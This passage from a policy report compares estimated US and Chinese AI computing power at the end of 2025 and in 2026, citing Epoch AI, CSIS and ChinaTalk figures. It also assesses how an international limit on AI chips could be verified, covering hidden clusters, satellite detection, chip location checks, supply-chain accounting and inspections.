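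Counting chips by location instead of ownership gives a slightly lower US figure. Epoch AI's customs study estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, which would be 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e. The difference is small because the chips foreign companies keep in the United States partly offset those American companies run abroad.

Epoch AI publishes no interval for the American total of 15.6 million. For individual chips and quarters, the top of its 90% interval is usually about twice the bottom, and the same ratio would put the total between roughly 11 and 22 million. That range is probably too wide, since errors for different chips partly cancel, and the estimate of Nvidia's shipments was within 7% of the company's own figures. But the number of American chips is less certain than one might expect from the audited accounts. Epoch AI puts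 Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, more than Epoch AI's whole estimate for what China had lawfully bought or received from Huawei.

Ordinary mistakes can also make the totals wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100e twice because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This probably explains why it first gave the five hyperscalers' share as about two thirds. Their 14.2 million H100e is 68% of the original total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million.

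### Why counting chips makes the gap look smaller

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares numbers of chips instead of computing power. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's figures for the same models are lower:

| Chips in China | CSIS | Epoch AI, via ChinaTalk | H100e per chip |
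|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 238,000 | 0.65 |
| H20 (CSIS: H20 and B20) | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 0.15 |
| Huawei 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 1.25 million | 0.56 |

CSIS included projected deliveries for 2025, but the April ban cut off sales of the H20, which explains part of the difference. The gap for the A800 and H800 must have another cause, because Nvidia had to stop selling those models to China in 2023.

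The last column shows why the ratio is so low. Counting chips gives an H20 the same weight as a B200, which is about 17 times as fast on paper. At the rates in the table, CSIS's 4.6 million Chinese chips come to about 1.9 million H100e, an average of 0.4 each. The average chip sold worldwide is about 1 H100e, so the 14.3 million American chips come to at least 14 million H100e. The ratio of computing power is then about 8 to 1, even though CSIS assumed a far larger number of Chinese chips than Epoch AI did.

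*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that a study by Epoch AI puts China's share at 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

CSIS also gives a ratio that errs in the opposite direction. It multiplies 2.2 million H100s at American AI developers by 4 petaflops each, gets about 8,840 EFLOPS, and calls this roughly 30 times China's target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025. But an H100 reaches 4 petaflops only when it uses 8-bit numbers and can skip zeros, whereas the Chinese target appears to be measured with 32-bit numbers. At ordinary 16-bit speeds, the same H100s amount to about 2,190 EFLOPS, less than three times the 748 EFLOPS of AI computing power that China reported for March 2025.

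### The ratio under each definition

The low case in this table combines the low end of the American range with the high end of the Chinese range, and the high case does the reverse. All rows except the last are in millions of H100e.

| What is compared, end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, without smuggling | 15.6 | 1.4 | 11 | 6.6 | 23 |
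| Chips owned, with smuggling | 15.6 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 19 |
| Chips in the country | 14.4 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Chips usable, with rentals moved to China | 14.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Number of chips (CSIS) | 14.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | – | – |

Changing only the definition moves the ratio in H100e from 11 to 5, so a ratio quoted without its definition means little. In the third row, the customs study's own shares, 72% and 10%, give a similar ratio of 7.2. The fourth row treats all rented chips as American-owned and subtracts them from the American total. Some belong to companies in other countries, such as Aolani in Malaysia, so the true ratio is slightly higher.

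The low and high cases are extremes. The 1.9 in the fourth row would be right only if Epoch AI had overestimated American ownership by about 40% and every part of ChinaTalk's estimate was at its upper limit.

### What 2026 has changed

No one has published a comparable set of national totals for 2026, but the available figures suggest that the American lead has grown. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. It expects Huawei to ship 880,000, which is less than 4% as much. That share rises to at most 6% if we take the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia. The gap looks much smaller by number of chips, with 5.9 million from Nvidia and 1.5 million from Huawei. If the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong all reached Chinese users, those chips and Huawei's combined would still have only 6%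 of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

Google's supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, slightly more than ChinaTalk's total for all AI chips in China at the end of 2025.

The US share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. About 4 million H100e were sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, sales in the first half of 2026 would be roughly 11 million H100e, with about 9 million going to the US. China's official total rose by 600,000 H100e over the same six months, which puts the ratio of US to Chinese additions at 15 to 1. The official series is an unreliable measure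 of new chips, but even if China had added twice as much, the ratio would be nearly as high as the ratio for chips already in the two countries.

Corvino's projections for China at the end of 2026 are far higher, at about 5 million H100e if inference doubles, 11 million if it grows fivefold and 22 million if it grows tenfold. These figures are the projected demand if utilization stays at 20%, and Chinese companies have no known way to meet the higher ones. To reach 11 million, they would have to obtain more than 8 million H100e in a year, over nine times Huawei's expected output. If Chinese AI use grows fivefold, companies will have to use their existing chips much more intensively, rent far more computing power abroad or run more efficient models.

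### Which errors matter for the comparison

Some errors have little effect on the ratio between the American and Chinese totals. If Epoch AI assigned too many Nvidia chips to Microsoft and too few to Amazon, the American total stays the same. If it overestimated the price of an H100, it undercounted both H100s for all American buyers and smuggled chips in cases known only by their dollar value. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that two companies' intervals can overlap even when one almost certainly has more Nvidia chips than the other, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold.

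Installation delays also cancel out if they are equally long in both countries. Even if only 60% of American chips were running and all of China's were, the United States would still have about five times as many H100e in operation as China.

Other errors affect mainly one country. Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and CSIS all relied on SemiAnalysis for their Huawei estimates, so their agreement doesn't confirm those estimates. An error there would have a modest effect, however. With the mix of chips that Bernstein expected for 2025, China's total would fall by 140,000 H100e and the ownership ratio would rise from 8.6 to 9.3. Errors about rented chips matter more because they change both countries' totals.

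The largest distortion shared by all the H100e estimates comes from the unit itself, because the two countries own different kinds of chips. Counting each H20 as one H100e, which its value for inference might justify, would raise China's total to 3.1 million and lower the ownership ratio to 5. For training, it makes sense to exclude the H20s and count each Ascend 910C as the 0.6 H100e that DeepSeek measured, which lowers China's total to 1.5 million and raises the ratio to more than 10. The United States therefore has a much larger lead in computing power for training models than for running them, and a single ratio hides this difference.

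The United States leads under every combination of these errors. At the end of 2025, American companies owned more than five times as much computing power as the top of the range for chips located in China. The evidence that the lead is growing is also fairly strong, because it comes from chip makers' accounts as well as customs records and does not depend on the exact size of China's stock.

The estimates are too uncertain to support several other common claims. Zakaria's medians suggest that China smuggled in about as much computing power as it lawfully bought, but the interval for smuggling runs from less than half to almost three times the lawful amount. China's share of the world's usable computing power could be from 9% to 24%.

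The totals also leave open whether China has enough chips for a leading AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the chips in China is slightly higher than OpenAI's figure, and even the low end of its range nearly equals Anthropic's. CSIS argues that having enough for one developer matters more than the national ratio, because China needs only enough concentrated computing power for one company to keep up. China's chips are now spread among many companies and local governments, and no public record shows how many a single Chinese developer could combine for one training run.

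## Does uneven visibility make restraint one-sided?

Under an agreement to limit AI computing power, each government would give up an advantage, believing that the other was doing the same. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that such restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States could never have that confidence. They argue that American companies would mostly obey a limit because American law enforces treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and consider it almost impossible to verify such a government's compliance.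 They add that a limit only the United States obeyed would help China catch up.

Suppose an agreement froze both countries' stocks at their level at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips in China is 1.82 million H100e, and the top of its range is 3.0 million. China could therefore add nearly 1.2 million H100e, about two thirds of its estimated stock, and stay within that range.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger on law than on records. American companies' accounts would not expose the same violation as clearly as Dodge and Hochberg suppose. At 2024 prices, B200 systems equivalent to 1.2 million H100s cost about $18 billion. That is less than a tenth of the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and none of them reports its spending on AI chips separately. Permits have gaps too, as the turbines at Southaven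 showed, but opponents there could sue and publish drone footage, which would be very risky at a Chinese site. Employees, reporters, neighbors and courts are more likely than accounts to expose American cheating.

Chinese officials would also have doubts. American companies own a roughly estimated 11 to 22 million H100e of computing power, a range so wide that an official with only public records could not rule out a hidden American stock several times as large as China's total.

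### What a million hidden H100e could do

CSIS's point about concentration suggests a reply: a hidden stock matters only if one developer can use enough of it at once. A million H100e would be enough for any of these:

- one site almost as large as Colossus 2
- ten clusters of 100,000 H100e, roughly the largest American training runs when CSIS wrote
- 12 sites like Huawei's at Horinger
- 84% of the computing power that Anthropic used in December 2025

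The error range is thus wide enough to hide a leading developer. But the chips that analysts cannot account for may be spread across many places. Smugglers have mostly sold them in lots of hundreds or a few thousand, so a government that wanted a frontier cluster would have to collect them from many owners.

A country might not need to put all the chips for a secret training run in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about training runs spread over many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they think is probably too little to reveal it. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so in three years the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

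At 5,000 H100e per site, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 20 sites, and one of a million would need 200. Every extra site adds builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk. If each site had a 2% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, there would be a 67% chance that all 20 escaped notice, but less than a 2% chance that all 200 did. The assumed discovery rate is only an illustration, and discoveries would not be independent, because one defector might know about every site. Even so, dispersal protects a small secret project much better than a large one.

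### The chance of finding a secret site

The most detailed public study of this question is by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. They asked at what size a data center stops looking different from other buildings:

| Computing power (H100e) | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
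| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner does try, though they think hiding a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult.

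Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on one test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

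The threshold also depends on the chips. Ten megawatts would support about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's efficiency but about 11,800 at Colossus 2's, so a secret site with smuggled Blackwells could have more than twice as much computing power as one with Huawei chips before it became conspicuous.

Satellite images can reveal large new sites early in both countries. Epoch AI's images of Horinger show land clearing in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was in operation in June 2025. A developer who converted an existing factory would give much less warning. CSIS suggests that China could put clusters in aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near large hydroelectric dams, where high electricity use is normal. Even when a site is found, the number of chips it holds can remain uncertain, as the wide range for Horinger shows, so a cap on each site would need inspectors as well as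 satellites.

Koopmanschap and Barten also tried to estimate by subtraction how large a hidden stock could be. Of 20.2 million chips (their figures match Epoch AI's counts in H100e), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They judge, without a calculation, that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for worldwide. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, would account for about two thirds of that million.

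The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a proposal for an American-Chinese agreement in July 2026, gives a lower estimate. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of its *Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes competent American enforcement. It equals 20,000 to 280,000 H100e of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

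The top of that range is below 290,000 H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips. Both estimates can be right, since American intelligence may know where many smuggled chips are and inspectors could find more. The share would also shrink as the lawful stock grew. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, 660,000 H100e falls from 3.3% of the total to 1.3%, though new smuggling would raise that share.

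Estimates of what a hidden stock of this size could achieve are even less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that, by the group's calculation, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The group's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power makes that process six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the effect compounds, a hundredth of the computing power would make it 36 times slower, with the same interval giving a range of about 12 to 64.

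The result also depends on the kind of limit. Under *Plan A*, declared projects keep growing under supervision, so a secret one falls behind. If an agreement instead shut down most AI chips, a hidden cluster of 280,000 H100e might be the most powerful one still running. A loose limit carries a different risk. *Plan A* cites the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that a large supervised stock of chips could quickly be redirected if the agreement collapsed.

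### Whose records are missing

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the computing power that China can use is about 3.1 million H100e wide. Most of that width comes from chips that American companies designed:

| Component | Width of interval (H100e) | Share of total width | Where the best records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.20 million | 39% | cloud providers, many of them American |
| Smuggled | 1.15 million | 38% | server makers, resellers, buyers in China |
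| Made in China | 0.54 million | 18% | Huawei, other designers and their factories |
| Bought lawfully | 0.18 million | 6% | Nvidia and AMD |

If cloud providers disclosed exactly how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, the interval would shrink to about 1.9 million. The US government could achieve much of this through customer-identification rules, without waiting for an agreement with China.

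Disclosure by American companies would help less with a limit on chips inside China. Without the rented chips, smuggling accounts for more than 60% of the range's remaining width, and Nvidia's sales records do not show where a diverted chip ended up. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warns that even when H200s are sold lawfully, the license conditions remain hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

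### Why today's records may not last

Much of the current evidence exists because someone wanted attention. Cambricon and SpaceX disclosed chip numbers to investors, gray-market sellers advertise to find customers, and Chinese provinces compete in national rankings. Under a limit on AI computing power, a large number could become evidence of a violation, so all of them would have a reason to report less or nothing.

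Buyers would also change their behavior if China signed a limit. C4ADS reported in September 2026 that Chinese institutions, most of them tied to the government and the defense industry, had obtained restricted chips bundled into larger contracts. Researchers can find such contracts partly because the purchases break American law but not Chinese law. Under a limit, the same contracts could prove that the Chinese government had broken its commitment.

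*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore predicts that open sources will be useful mainly for detecting rule-breakers who don't hide their work. For secret projects, it recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals. These methods would probably work better in the United States, where employees can speak to the press more safely than in China.

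China has narrowed foreigners' access to other data. In spring 2023, the academic database CNKI suspended many foreign institutions' access to its statistical yearbooks, and Wind, a financial data service, stopped giving overseas clients some company registration data. Registration data help show who owns an unfamiliar company, which is often the first step in tracing a data center. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of espionage to documents and data related to national security, which gives Chinese consultants reason to be careful with foreign clients. Customs figures, annual reports and the national computing total have remained public.

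CSIS expects China to go further and conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, so the United States might learn of major advances one to two years late. If China's stock of AI computing power grew as fast as the world's, even a year-old count would miss more than half of it.

The United States has also moved toward less disclosure. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required companies to report large computing clusters. That September, he called for listed companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. This change would delay some of the best evidence on American spending by three months.

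### Location checks, chip accounting and inspections

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This is precise enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported American chips. Beijing has objected to the idea. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip.

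A rule requiring a check in exported chips would reveal nothing about chips in the United States. In China, it would miss the 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-designed chips, and probably most of the American chips already there. To treat both countries equally, an agreement would have to require the same check in Huawei's chips and let each government query the other's chips.

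**Supply-chain accounting.** Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes a procedure in which the leading chip makers hand over their production and sales records, and auditors compare these with the computing power that each side declares. Any difference is computing power that still has to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few companies make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines.

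TSMC's records would cover nearly everything for the United States, but auditors would need access to SMIC to cover China. They would also have to count working dies, memory stacks or finished chips, because a count of wafers alone doesn't show how many dies work. At 5,000 wafers a month, a yield of 40% instead of 20% would supply enough extra dies for 480,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, or roughly 370,000 H100e. Past production would be hard to reconstruct, so accounting protects an agreement better against new chips than against a stock hidden before it began.

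*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty based on declared sites and inspections. Governments would require reports on every cluster larger than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Large data centers could stay where they are under supervision, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger ones and use them remotely. Satellites could not find 16 chips, so the treaty relies on sales records and interviews with technicians to detect clusters that small. Scher and colleagues call secret projects with undeclared chips a significant challenge.

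*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests two further checks: visits to suspicious buildings, and reviews of data center designs to rule out hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear plants in a similar way.

These proposals differ on how soon inspections could start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center that protects each side's secrets. An AI Frontiers article proposes starting right away, with each country's inspectors working inside the other's AI companies and reading their logs, code and messages. This would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that both governments can steal most of these anyway.

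According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, *Plan A* estimates that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center, and that about 99% of AI computing power is in large sites that governments could declare. Epoch AI's database, which lists sites that outsiders have located, covers about 46%.

Inspections would reveal more about both countries than any public record does, and would uncover the chip counts that American companies withhold. There is a partial precedent in China, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already conducts inspections with Chinese regulators, as *Local detours on a narrow path* points out. But China is a recognized nuclear power, so the agency can inspect only civil facilities that China has offered. An AI agreement would have to allow inspections of sites that neither government had declared.

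In late 2026 the two governments were not close to such an agreement. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in September that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The Center for American Progress wanted talks planned for that month to cover the pace of AI development, but expected no treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander argued that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and leave out export controls (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).
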